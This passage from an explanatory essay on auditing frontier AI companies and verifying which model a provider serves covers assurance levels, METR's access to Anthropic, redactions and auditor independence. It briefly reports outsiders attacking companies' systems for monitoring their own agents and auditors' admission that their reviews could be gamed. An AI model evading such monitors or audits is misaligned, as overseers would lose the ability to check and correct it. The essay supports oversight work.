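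| Auditors | Confidential records that a company shares | Whether its public claims match its internal evidence |
| Regulators | Documents they can legally demand | Whether it met its legal duties |

Software should do the repetitive checks, because a claims handler won't compare 64-character hashes every morning. People can then spend their time on questions software can't settle, such as whether a test was sensible. Outside researchers can do some of this, though some providers' terms restrict benchmarking. For a closed model, much of the relevant evidence is confidential, so the insurer has to rely on an auditor or a regulator to examine it.

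### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public information and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

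| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Whether a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | How the company as a whole handles its risks | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across systems and internal processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
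| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That there was no deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the leading companies. Depending on the level, an auditor might interview staff and see a model's internals, records of safety decisions, and how the company trained the model and divides up its computing power. The company could show particularly sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

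Only AAL-4 would rule out serious deception. At the levels feasible today, a company could conceivably show its auditor a different model from the one it sells, and the auditor might not notice. Attestation or proofs of inference could help auditors detect the switch.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days. For the insurer, an audit of one snapshot would expire once the provider switched to another, but only if the provider disclosed the switch or someone detected it.

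The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit from more demand for it.

### What companies have adopted since

Outside assessment has expanded considerably in 2026, mostly through voluntary agreements. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders attacked companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that even a little outside checking is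 worthwhile.

Six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

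- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level.
- **Second tier:** evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact material, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- **Third tier:** evaluators get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Only METR has this so far.

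The six METR employees have company laptops and office space, but they are not allowed to access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Their access looks closest to AAL-2, though the match is only approximate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from a separate project that began before the October arrangement, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The project shows that an outsider can find a lot, though little of it may reach the public.

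*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's internal information from August 12 to October 29. METR got benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's longer list of what it received, which includes staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

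Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

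METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate slightly under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

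The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers little idea how close to 2 the estimate was or how unsure the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Somebody had to read both versions to find the problem with the public wording, because a signature or log would not have exposed it.

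### What a reader can confirm

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but not what the material was. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

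A reader can look up Anthropic's public statement and rerun tests on released models. But Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a one-time jump. The internal models, which readers can't test, made that argument much harder to sustain.

The quotations from the private report are easier to believe because Anthropic could have removed them and didn't. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

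That is a serious reason, and it may justify withholding particular training methods, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether it justifies withholding most of the key evidence. METR could at least publish a hash of the full report, so that an investigator who later obtains a copy can verify it.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public, so the heavy redactions don't show how the arrangement will work.

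### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that supervises auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

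METR avoids part of the problem by relying on donations, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. A company can withdraw these. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported, in the first NDTV article, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

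METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Publication terms can distort the record even if the auditor is independent. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto their review, although it removed nothing and their conclusions didn't change. METR (2026) explains that Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text. If companies can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones they allow.

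### Can an audit become a formality?

METR looked at the staff survey's sample size, its questions and what conclusions the answers could support. An auditor using a checklist to confirm only that Anthropic had surveyed its staff would have passed that item even if the survey was weak.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that the science is too young for settled standards. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. Six weeks later, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from doing much of this in its own assessment.

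Cotra's criticism applies mainly to broad claims about risk. Software can already check that a file has a certain hash, and a tester can repeat a measurement if the conditions are clear. For broad claims, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. That should help, but readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement more, which is a reason to publish the evidence behind it.

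Auditors may also be easier to deceive than their reports suggest. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff acknowledged that their practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Costs and false reassurance

A deep audit takes staff time that a small developer may not have. During METR's assessment, two of Anthropic's leading specialists on measuring speedup met often with METR's team and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data. A company with 20 employees could hardly spare two people for this.

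Brundage and colleagues would reserve AAL-2 for the leading companies, which limits the burden. But they define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, which could include a small company's open-weight model. For smaller developers, it would make sense to require the cheap measures first, such as signing files and publishing test settings.

Giving auditors access also creates security risks. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers have good reason to target an auditor that holds several companies' secrets.

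Customers may also read more into an audit than it supports. An insurer that sees METR's name in the Opus 5.5 system card might take it as a general endorsement. METR's summary covers AI research. It doesn't assess the model's alignment or test how well the model summarizes insurance claims, and it wasn't meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. A standard report format that states the scope and assurance level would help people who read the report, but many will only see that an audit took place.

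### What a failed check should trigger

The response should depend on how likely a false alarm is and how much harm a delay could do.

| Failed check | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or file hash | Refuse to load the model | Download it again, then contact the publisher |
| Attestation | Don't send the letter | Use a verified machine or handle the letter by hand |
| Log proof | Save both signed roots | Show them to other customers and the auditor |
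| Statistical test of a hosted model | Repeat the test | Ask the provider what it is running |
| Published score that others can't repeat | Stop relying on the score | Test the model again and publish a correction |

Software can automatically refuse files with the wrong hash, even when the cause is only an interrupted download. The insurer should keep an older verified copy of the model to use until the problem is fixed. If staff can click past a warning, they probably will when they have a backlog of claims.

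Statistical tests call for more caution. Suppose one host in 100 cheats, and a test catches every cheat but also flags 1% of honest hosts. Among 100 hosts, the test would flag the cheat and about one honest host on average, so about half the flags would be wrong. Repeating the test removes chance errors but not errors with a lasting cause, such as a system prompt the host openly adds.

If the insurer confirms that the provider served the wrong model, it should use its log to find the affected summaries and have someone compare them with the letters. It should also tell policyholders if a bad summary affected their claims.

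The law covers only some of these failures. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for, among other things, giving misleading information in response to a formal request. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither rule is much help to an insurer that paid for one model and got another, though the insurer could sue for breach of contract.

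The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, may give EU insurers stronger rights. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the insurer's contract must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The insurer must also be able to end the contract after a significant breach. Whether this covers a summary tool depends on how much the insurer's claims handling relies on it.

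Other insurers have to negotiate such terms themselves. A contract could require the provider to sign each response with the snapshot's name, report any substitution within a few days, redo the affected summaries and refund the difference in price. It could also let the insurer run its own tests. The insurer would still need attestation, a proof or a replay to show which model had actually run.
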